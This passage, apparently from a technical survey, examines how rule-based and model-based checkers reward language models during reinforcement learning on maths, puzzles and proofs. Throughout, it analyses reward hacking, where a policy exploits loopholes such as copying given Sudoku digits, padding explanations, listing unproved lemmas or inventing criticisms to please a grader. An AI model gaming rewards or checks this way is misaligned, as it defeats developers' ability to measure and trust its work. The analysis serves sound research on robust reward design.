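Xin's rewrites come from a program, so they cannot show how often a checker misreads what a language model writes. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real model responses. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Prime Verifier scored the responses. It rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then marked these again, and a response counted as correct only if both models agreed that it was.

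By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, a million in all, so the false negatives were under 9% of the total. That is still a lot of missing reward, and it was spread unevenly across sources. In one, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

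Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven groups, with 31 finer types. These examples are from their list.

| Group | Reference | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
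| Symbols | α, β | a, b |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. This differs from Xin's result mainly because Xin's method only covers changes that provably preserve the meaning, and no program can prove that "odd" is an adequate answer to a question about the number of participants. The evidence from real responses is more useful for deciding what to fix first.

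However, the 38.5% figure relies on a fairly generous idea of correctness. 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7, and whether it deserves full marks depends on the question. A relative tolerance of 0.0001 would accept it, but the much stricter one above would not. Xu and colleagues also count 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, which many teachers would mark wrong. So some of the 38.5% are judgement calls, although the exact equivalences in the table are clearly errors by the checker.

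### Asking a small model after a rejection

To recover the lost rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recognise false negatives. It has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Some examples were real responses and others were variants that a larger model generated. TinyV receives the question, the reference and the policy's final answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct.

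During training, Prime Verifier checks each response first. If it accepts the response, the reward is 1. If it rejects the response, TinyV decides the reward. Running TinyV only on rejected responses saves computation, and adding it to training created only 6% overhead. Because TinyV can change a reward only from 0 to 1, it can correct false negatives but not false positives, and it adds a false positive whenever it accepts a wrong answer. That seems a reasonable trade for mathematics, where rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but have an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93, according to Gupta and Joshi.

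Xu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. They assembled the 250 questions in HardVerify-Math because the answers are hard to check. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
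| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

The average gain is 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, but most of it comes from HardVerify-Math. Without that benchmark, the first model gains only 0.2 points and the second 1.6. The results on AMC, a school competition, are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so with TinyV the first model gets one fewer question right and the second gets four more.

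Prime Verifier had already produced false negatives on all 5,000 training questions, so TinyV's benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture. However, the scoring may understate that benefit. Xu and colleagues used language models to mark HardVerify-Math but Prime Verifier to mark the other three tests. A policy trained with TinyV is under less pressure to avoid answer forms that Prime Verifier rejects, so it may have solved some problems on those three tests without getting credit. There is good evidence that TinyV helps with answers that are awkward to check, but it is less clear whether it makes a model much better at mathematics in general.

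### Reading the reference answer

A checker must parse both the reference answer and the response, and it can parse either one incorrectly. For their Skywork models, He and colleagues used Math-Verify after finding that two older checkers accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. Their reward function works as follows.

1. Take the answer that appears after the reasoning.
2. Parse it with Math-Verify and convert the result back to a string.
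3. If this string is identical to the reference, accept the answer.
4. Otherwise, put the reference in a box, as if a model had written it, and let Math-Verify compare the two.

They call the boxing in the last step crucial because parsing the bare reference can change the mathematical expression, but they don't report how many verdicts the boxing changed. The fix is consistent with Xin's audit, in which a single extra character around a correct expression could change the verdict. Boxing the reference means Math-Verify parses it in the same format as the model's answer. He and colleagues warn that Math-Verify can still make mistakes on unusual formats and on problems with several answers.

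Sometimes the program cannot read the reference answer, and the developer must decide what reward to give. The early code of Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, gave every response 1.0 in this case, so even a nonsense response got full marks for accuracy. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule in an appendix on typical reward functions, where it applies to both the plain accuracy reward and a version that gives shorter correct answers more reward.

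The Open-R1 function searched only for LaTeX, so it could fail to read a reference answer as simple as "6", and it gave a reward of 1 when that happened. In *Fix accuracy reward for math*, lewtun (2025) pointed out that the reward curve could therefore start high. The fix, adopted on 1 April 2025, let the function read plain numbers and corrected the order in which it passed the two answers to Math-Verify. When the function still cannot read a reference answer, it now returns no reward value instead of 1, so that training ignores the example.

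Before that, contributors had debated other values. In *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics*, agulati18 proposed a neutral 0.5 for problems with unreadable reference answers and argued against skipping them, because they may be harder and leaving them out would make a model look more accurate than it is. That is a fair concern, but 0.5 doesn't measure accuracy either. Skipping the problems and reporting how many were skipped would be more informative.

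In the simplest case, choosing 0, 0.5 or 1 makes no difference to GRPO training. All rollouts for a problem share one reference, so they all receive the same reward, and subtracting the group mean leaves each with an advantage of zero. The bug then distorts the logged rewards and wastes the rollouts, but it does not reinforce wrong answers.

The cancellation stops working if the developer rescales the rewards afterwards, as *DRA-GRPO* proposes. To encourage varied solutions, it divides each reward by 1 + S, where S is the response's total similarity to the others in its group. Suppose two responses to a problem with an unreadable reference both receive 1.0, and their values of S are 3 and 4. Their adjusted rewards are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/5 = 0.20. Training would favor the more unusual response, whether or not either was correct. *DRA-GRPO* does not report how many of its references were unreadable,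 so the size of this effect in its experiments is unknown.

TRL has also changed its rule. According to the documentation for version 0.25.0, the program compares the two answers as normalised text if it cannot parse them. The current version instead skips any example whose reference it cannot parse. Skipping is safer because it cannot reward a wrong answer, but it discards problems that a text comparison could have marked correctly. For example, if the reference was "odd", the older rule would have rewarded a response of "odd".

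### Wrong reference answers

A reference answer can also be readable but wrong. Even a perfect checker then makes both kinds of error on the same problem, because it rejects the correct answer and rewards responses that match the wrong one. Xin's method cannot detect this because it treats every reference as correct. Xu and colleagues found three wrong references while re-marking rejected responses, but they did not search for them systematically.

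He and colleagues filtered for wrong reference answers. They used Math-Verify to extract the answer from each problem's written solution, compared it with the listed answer, and kept the problem only if the two matched. This catches copying errors, but not a solution that is itself wrong. They also removed problems that their starting model failed in all 16 attempts, which should eliminate many wrong references but also removes problems that are merely very difficult.

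Some bad problems survived both filters. One was "Which number is greater than 0.7", without its list of options. The model had matched the reference at least once in 16 attempts, even though the question doesn't give enough information to determine the intended answer. He et al. suggest that the model may have trained on similar problems or that the answer was easy to guess. They then had two larger language models vote on each problem's quality and removed between 1,000 and 2,000 more.

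## How are unfinished and partly correct answers scored?

A checker can compare a response with the reference answer only if the response contains an answer. Some responses reach the length limit before giving one, some end without settling on one, and others are only partly correct. The developer has to choose a reward for each case, and the choice affects how the policy handles problems that are too long or too hard for it.

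### Responses that hit the length limit

Developers cap the number of tokens in a rollout because long responses take a lot of compute to generate. A response that hits the cap stops there, often in the middle of a calculation. If the verifier finds no answer, it usually gives the response the same reward as a wrong answer.

A low cap can make a model look much less capable than it is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the cap while testing a model, with no training involved.

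| Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Only 40.8% of responses finished within 256 tokens. Accuracy was higher than that, so at least a tenth of all responses must have stated the right answer before being cut off. Most of the failures at this limit were on problems the model could solve with a slightly higher limit.

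When a rollout scores 0 because it hit the length cap, training penalizes the reasoning that came before the cutoff. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, one reaches the right answer, one reaches a wrong answer, and two are reasoning soundly when they hit the cap. If the verifier gives the unfinished ones 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The two sound attempts get the same negative advantage as the wrong answer.

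*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried two remedies. The simpler one, masking (called "overlong filtering" in the paper), leaves unfinished responses out of the update, so in the example only the right answer and the wrong answer would affect the policy.

The second remedy is a length penalty that starts before the cap and grows gradually. For a response y with |y| tokens, it is

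R_length(y) = 0 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache

R_length(y) = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max

R_length(y) = −1 if |y| > L_max

L_max is the hard limit, 20,480 tokens in these experiments, and L_cache is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. A response can therefore use 16,384 tokens without penalty. The program adds the penalty to a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A right answer that takes 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A right answer that uses all 20,480 tokens scores 0, so any right answer within the limit still scores higher than a short wrong answer, which gets −1.

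*DAPO* reports scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for a 32-billion-parameter model. Each row of its comparison adds one change to the row above.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of unfinished responses | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
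| + replacement of groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Masking probably did not contribute to the final score of 50, although the comparison seems to show that both it and the length penalty did. According to nano-verl's *Recipe*, documentation for code that implements the method, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlapped with the length penalty. The two overlap because masking removes the responses that would receive the full penalty. The score of 36 is still evidence that masking works better than a flat punishment.

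The benefit of masking also depends on the length cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with caps of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each stage compared masking unfinished responses with giving them a negative reward, starting both runs from the same model. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses hit the cap at the start of training. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000.

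At 32,000 tokens, masking scored slightly lower than the negative reward, with 70.2 compared with 71.4 on AIME 2024 and 62.3 compared with 63.5 on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues estimate that averaging 64 attempts per problem gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on AIME 2024. The gap was wider on one set of programming problems (45.1 compared with 48.0), and the negative reward scored higher on all four tests, so it probably has a real but modest advantage. Given the same standard deviation, *DAPO*'s six-point gain from masking is much harder to attribute to chance in the test, although neither estimate accounts for differences between training runs.

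The likely explanation is that different caps cut off different kinds of response. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which compares common training techniques, also found that masking helped substantially with a cap of 8,000 tokens but had limited benefit at 20,000. At the higher cap, the unfinished responses were mostly unproductive, and masking made responses longer. A policy that is stuck gets a negative advantage if it finishes with a wrong answer, but under masking it gets no direct penalty if it rambles until it hits the cap. Before choosing a rule, a developer should read a sample of unfinished responses to see whether they contain sound work or repetition.

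Not all the evidence supports short caps. Liu and colleagues note that the Skywork team saw no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens.

Even with masking, a short cap favours solutions that fit, because a correct solution that doesn't fit gets no reward. During Liu and colleagues' 8,000-token stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6. But this stage helped later. After the next stage, with a cap of 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7, while a model that had skipped the short stage levelled off at 51.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short cap taught the model to reason concisely, which left it more room for hard problems.

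### Is no answer worth more than a wrong one?

Most correctness rewards give a missing answer no more than a wrong one, so a policy that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. With Xie and colleagues' scores for Knights and Knaves puzzles (1 for format, then 2 for a right answer or −1.5 for a wrong one), a well-formatted guess that is right with probability p earns on average

1 + 2p − 1.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 0.5

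A well-formatted response with no readable answer scores 1 − 2 = −1. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores −0.5, so guessing always scores higher than giving no readable answer.

With three characters there are 2³ = 8 possible answers. A random guess is right with probability 1/8 and earns about −0.06 on average, while an honest "I cannot tell" earns almost a whole point less. A right answer earns 3 in total, so the incentive to guess matters mainly on puzzles the policy can't solve, which are most of them early in training.

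A developer can change this by giving "I cannot tell" a score of its own. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention N, answering pays only when

p > (N − W) / (R − W)

In Xie and colleagues' scheme, a correct answer earns R = 3 and a wrong answer earns W = −0.5. If an abstention earned 0, guessing would score better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 0.5/3.5 = 1/7. In a three-person puzzle with eight equally likely answers, that chance is 1/8, so the policy would do better to abstain. Ruling out two answers would raise the chance to 1/6, and guessing would then be better. However, a weak policy could learn to abstain on every hard problem and never produce the occasional correct answer it needs to learn from.

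Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take a different approach and have the policy state how confident it is. They cite earlier work on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions, which found that training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), still asks for an answer every time, but the policy adds a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

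R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 loses only 0.25.

Damani and colleagues prove that the policy gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. If an answer is right with probability p and the policy states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A random guess at the three-person puzzle would still get a small positive reward on average, 1/64 or about 0.016, if the policy stated a confidence of 1/8. With a stated confidence of 1, the average would be −0.75.

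Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a policy could get a perfect score every time by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The same strategy works if the developer keeps the correctness term but replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly reported at 50% confidence, would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh any fixed reward for being right.

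The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. The table also shows the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error |
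|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 62.1% | 0.03 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much more accurate and lowered answer accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty was not enough by itself. The model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when given the same instructions.

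In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration only on unfamiliar kinds of problem, although they write more broadly that it hurts calibration. On the tasks used in training, the correctness reward reduced the calibration error, probably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. On other tasks, training on mathematics with this reward raised the error from 0.45 to 0.49, while RLCR lowered it to 0.25.

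A low calibration error also doesn't mean the confidence is useful for judging a particular answer. A model that was right 73% of the time and always said "73%" would have almost no calibration error, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one; chance would give 0.5. On mathematics, RLCR scored 0.67. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right scored 0.78, but running a second model takes more computation.

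The model also learns to predict whether the verifier will accept its answer, and the verifier can be wrong. If the verifier regularly rejects correct answers written as decimals, the reward favours low confidence in those answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning, but the reward would still depend on the verifier.

### Partial credit

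Many puzzles and some mathematics problems have answers with several parts. Xie and colleagues score such answers all or nothing, so a response that identifies six of a puzzle's seven characters correctly gets the same −1.5 as one that gets them all wrong. *DAPO*'s data set also makes scoring all or nothing, by rewriting problems so that each answer is a single whole number. If the answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changes the question to ask for a + b + c. This makes answers easier to check, but errors can cancel out. A model that arrives at (2 + √5)/3 when the correct value is (3 + √5)/2 would still be marked correct, because both give 10.

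All-or-nothing scoring gives a policy little to learn from if it almost never gets everything right. For this reason, He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffThinker*, used partial credit when they trained models that read puzzles from images. Their Sudoku reward was the share of the 81 cells that matched the solution, provided that the response contained exactly 81 digits. For mazes and other navigation puzzles, they rewarded the longest correct prefix:

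reward = number of correct moves before the first error / number of moves in the reference route

Scoring a Sudoku by the fraction of correct cells rewards a response for copying the digits already filled in. Some of the training puzzles had 30 of these, so a response that copies them and gets every other cell wrong earns 30/81 = 0.37. If it fills the other 51 cells at random, it gets about one in nine right and earns roughly 0.44. The prefix rule, by contrast, can reject a valid solution. On an open grid, "right, down" and "down, right" lead to the same square, but if the reference is "right, down", the other route earns 0.

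Under GRPO, the 0.37 for copying the given digits cancels out of the advantages once every rollout earns it. A bigger problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify small differences in score. Suppose four rollouts copy the given digits, guess the rest, and get 35, 36, 36 and 37 cells right. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. One lucky digit therefore earns almost as strong an update as a full solution among three complete failures, which gets +1.73. Scoring only the blank cells would stop rewarding copying, but it would not solve this second problem.

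After GRPO training, the larger of the two models that He, Qu and colleagues tested solved 3 of 100 Sudokus with 45 given digits, 1 of 100 with 40, and none with 35. It solved no mazes. But on small grids with holes to avoid, its success rate rose from 51% to 90% at size four and from 26% to 58% at size eight. The experiments had no all-or-nothing run for comparison, used only four rollouts per puzzle, and made a single pass through the data. The models also had to read each puzzle from an image. The poor Sudoku results therefore show that partial credit was not enough in this set-up, but not that it did harm.

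The strongest case for partial credit comes from a direct comparison in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a model solves puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. The puzzles are mazes and FlowFree, in which the player joins pairs of coloured endpoints with paths that fill the grid without crossing. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

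| Reward | Mazes | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| All or nothing | 72.9 | 2.5 |
| Partial credit | 72.2 | 7.9 |

All-or-nothing scoring worked as well as partial credit on mazes, which the model already solved two times out of three, but it achieved almost nothing on FlowFree. GRPO compared 16 videos for each puzzle. If every FlowFree puzzle had the same 2.4% success rate, all 16 videos would fail about 68% of the time, and the group would provide no training signal. The real share was probably higher because successes tend to cluster on easier puzzles. This explanation depends on how GRPO compares rewards, so it should also apply to language models, though the gain from partial credit may differ in size.

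Zhu and colleagues' FlowFree reward shares a weakness with the Sudoku reward. It gives a weight of 0.35 to preserving the endpoints in the picture, so a video can earn about a third of the reward without drawing a path. The maze reward avoids this problem by multiplying a score for connecting start and goal by a score for respecting the walls, so a straight line through the walls earns little. The FlowFree success rate still more than tripled after training, so a partial reward can be useful even if it gives some unearned credit, as long as real progress earns more. However, the model still failed more than nine FlowFree puzzles in ten. Developers should judge a run like this by the number of full solutions, because the partial reward can rise even when the model solves no puzzles.

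*Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (Gupta and Gupta, 2025) compares an all-or-nothing reward with a denser one in a small language model trained from scratch on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. The model solved 27.9% of the test puzzles before reinforcement learning and 32.6% after training with the all-or-nothing reward. Adding a second reward with a weight of 1% raised this to 36.3%.

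The second reward measures whether the model fills in the cells in the same order as a step-by-step solving program, regardless of whether the values are right, so it guides the method more than it gives partial credit for the answer. Weights of 5%, 10% and 25% gave similar results, between 35.2% and 35.5%. The weight may matter little because, when no rollout in a group solves the puzzle, the order reward is the only source of differences, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to the same size whatever the weight.

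The order reward also has a loophole. It averages only over cells that the response fills in exactly once, so a response that wrote one cell in the right position and then stopped would get the full order score. Dividing by nine, the number of cells in the solution, would close the loophole.

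## Can a reward measure whether a proof is complete?

A program can check exactly whether a proof in a formal language is complete. For proofs in ordinary prose, rewards have to rely on something easier to measure, such as the number of steps, the share of the evidence the response mentions, or a second model's opinion.

These measures need to detect gaps like the one in the half-proof about x² = 9, which shows that 3 and −3 are solutions but not that they are the only ones.

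### Counting steps

The crudest method counts phrases that usually introduce a step, such as "Step 1:", "First" or "Next". If a response contains k of these markers, a simple rule pays

reward = min(1, k/3)

Any response with at least three step markers earns the full reward of 1. For example, "Step 1: Read the problem. Step 2: Solve it. Step 3: Check the result" scores 1 although it contains no mathematics. A complete proof scores 0 if it has no markers, as in "x² = 9 means (x − 3)(x + 3) = 0, and a product of real numbers is zero only if one of the factors is zero, so x = 3 or x = −3."

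Because the reward is capped at 1, the policy can't gain by adding hundreds of markers. Under GRPO, the reward also cancels out of the advantage once every rollout in a group has at least three markers. Step counting is a format reward and does not measure completeness.

### Rewarding coverage of the evidence

A coverage reward depends on what the steps are about. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) used one to train models in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some observations. A judge model lists the details in the problem and checks whether the response connects each one to its chosen explanation.

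coverage = number of details addressed / number of details listed

The total reward is the average of coverage, correctness, and a score for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation instead of the other way round. In one example, the policy chose the right answer at three stages of training, but it addressed none of three details at the first stage, two at the second and all three at the last. A reward for correctness alone would have scored all three responses the same.

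On 11 tasks not in the training data, models trained this way scored on average 2.7 points higher than models trained for correctness alone. Salimi and colleagues tested the parts separately in two models. Adding coverage alone raised the average by only about half a point, while adding both process scores raised it by 2.2 points in one model and 3.5 in the other.

A response can also get a high coverage score for a bad explanation. In one test problem, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily, and the model has to decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only for correctness chose the star. It explained that tall buildings hid the sky, so Brad saw the star reflected in the water and was happy to have caught a rare sight. Coverage only requires an explanation to connect both observations to the chosen hypothesis, so this far-fetched story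 satisfies it even though the hypothesis is wrong.

Salimi and colleagues decided not to reward backtracking or expressions of uncertainty because a policy could hack those rewards with artificial self-corrections and hedging. They also acknowledge a possible circularity because models judged the reasoning in both training and evaluation, although the two judges were different models.

Coverage also fails to penalize irrelevant reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the effect of a similar omission on its decision tasks, where a program can determine exactly which reasons matter. When the reward checked only whether the stated reasons were sufficient, the policy learned to pad its explanations. It earned a lower true reward than with an exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most of them.

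Coverage is even less suitable for proofs because it is an average. A proof with nine of its ten necessary steps would score 0.9, even if the missing step was the only hard one.

### Checking new deductions with a solver

For logic puzzles, a program can check the steps themselves. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPRING, which has the policy write each step both in English and as a logical formula. SPRING then checks the formulas with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

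A step is *valid* if it follows from the puzzle's clues and general rules. A valid step is *novel* if it does not follow from the general rules, either alone or combined with the earlier steps, and is not equivalent to one of the clues. The definitions apply to the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver as follows.

| Step in the response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Oliver is a knight | Valid and novel |
| Oliver is not a knave | Valid, but follows from the previous step |
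| Each of them is a knight or a knave | True in every puzzle of this kind |
| Zoey is a knight | Contradicts the clues |
| Zoey is a knave | Valid, but equivalent to Oliver's clue |

The last verdict is odd because the definition treats a real deduction as a repeated clue. Oliver says, "I am a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Whether he is lying or telling the truth, he can say this exactly when Zoey is a knave, so the clue and the conclusion are logically equivalent.

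The full reward is

R = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × answer + (0.5 + 0.5 × answer) × process

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

A wrong answer halves the process credit. A response with perfect process scores and a wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.60, while a right answer with no process credit can earn 0.85. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved on the ZebraLogic benchmark. The first column shows results from the better of two runs that rewarded only the answer and readable output.

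| Model | Answer reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

Without the novelty score, the solver-based reward did worse than a simple answer reward for three of the four models, although on Knights and Knaves it still did better for all four. Ali and colleagues suggest that without the novelty score, the penalty for contradictions gives the policy too little positive guidance. The novelty score also made the reasoning more concise. Qwen3-4B's successful solutions averaged 22 steps with it and 35 without it.

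SPRING's results are good, but it does not measure completeness. Its consistency score shows only whether the steps and the final answer could all be true together. A response can make two correct deductions, state the answer without deriving it, and still pass. The same solver could test whether the steps rule out every other answer, but even this stricter test would not be enough, because the solver checks each step against all the clues. A policy could write the whole solution as its first step, and the solver would accept it as a valid and novel deduction.

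The policy might also split one deduction into two. For example, it could write "At least one of them is a knight" and then "Oliver is a knight", and both steps would count as novel. This would increase the reward if it counted novel steps, but not if it used the fraction of steps that were novel. The models seem not to have done this much, since their solutions were shorter.

### Grading the whole proof

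Most mathematical proofs are too varied for a solver to check step by step, so developers have trained language models to grade them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used three grades: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. The half-proof about x² = 9 should get 0, but a lenient grader could call the missing argument an omitted detail and give it 0.5.

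They first trained the grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored. If the grader's output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. The grader also had to list the problems it found, but the reward didn't depend on whether those problems were real, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it had invented the problems.

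To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check whether the problems reported by the first one exist and justify its score. The first grader's reward is multiplied by the result. The average quality of the criticism, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the first grader's scores. Some of that gain could come from the first grader learning what the second one scores highly.

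The next step was to train a model to write proofs. It had to write a proof, then criticise and score its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on whether the model's criticism is accurate and how close its grade is to the verifier's. These are the rewards when the criticism gets full marks.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
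|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model earns more reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming it is correct, and much more for fixing it, so it has a reason to look for gaps before it finishes. Mathematicians judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. This is good evidence that the whole system works, but it does not show how much the second grader contributed.

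### Marking schemes and points for stating a lemma

A marking scheme helps the judge further by listing what a proof of a particular problem needs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model using scores from 0 to 7. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, with checkpoints that earn points, claims that earn none, and deductions. In one example, showing that a sequence is bounded earns 4 points, showing that it is periodic earns 2, and one kind of partial argument earns at most 5.

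Training with these scores raised the model's result on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs, from 33.3% to 44.9%, but barely changed its result on a second set, IMO-ProofBench, which went from 39.5% to 40.0%. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the tests. But a much smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the training rewards. A policy is most likely to learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judge it trains against, so comparing the evaluator's grades with GPT-OSS-20B's would be more useful.

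The method for writing the schemes came from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). During the method's development, the team's experts complained that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. They called this the most significant problem to fix. A policy could exploit such a scheme by listing every result that might be relevant.

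The complaint concerns early versions, and the same experts were fairly positive overall. In the second round of testing, both rated 35 of 36 schemes at least 2 out of 3. A later example gives no credit for "merely stating theorems". But the problem may not have gone away completely, since the first checkpoint in the example from Qu and colleagues gives a point to responses that "state or prove" an inequality.

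The experts also found that partial credit usually followed the official solution, so a different approach that made real progress could earn too little. Removing the scheme is not a good fix, because with only a general instruction, all six judge models that Ma and colleagues tested scored higher than human experts on average, by 0.9 to 2.6 points out of 7. With the scheme, OpenAI's o3 was slightly too strict. When o3 also had a reference solution, its average bias almost disappeared.

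### Which errors do model judges miss?

Whether a gap matters depends on its role in the argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark two types of error in 888 proofs written by language models. A *fatal error* invalidates the overall argument, while a *recoverable error* is local and can be fixed with a small correction or some extra justification. The experts had to read each proof to the end because the first error was often minor and the fatal one came later.

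A solution to x² = 9 that states "x = ±3" without checking the two values has a gap that can be filled, but one that never rules out other values fails as a proof, even if every sentence in it is true.

Model judges accept too many invalid proofs. In tests by Kong and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its rate fell to 55.1% when it also had to identify the right errors and give sound reasons. The researchers selected proofs that were hard to judge, so these rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs. Training also tends to make proofs harder to judge, because a policy gets rewarded for the flawed proofs that its judge accepts.

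Kong and colleagues' pipeline runs its judge eight times and accepts a proof only if it passes every time. In a single check, gpt-oss-120b accepted 61.3% of invalid proofs and 95.2% of valid ones. If eight such checks made independent errors, requiring a proof to pass all of them would cut these rates to 2% and 67%. The actual benefit is smaller because repeated checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors.

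### When completeness rises and quality falls

The most detailed evidence on what happens when a model is rewarded for covering a list of required content comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a judge decided whether the response met each one.

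reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

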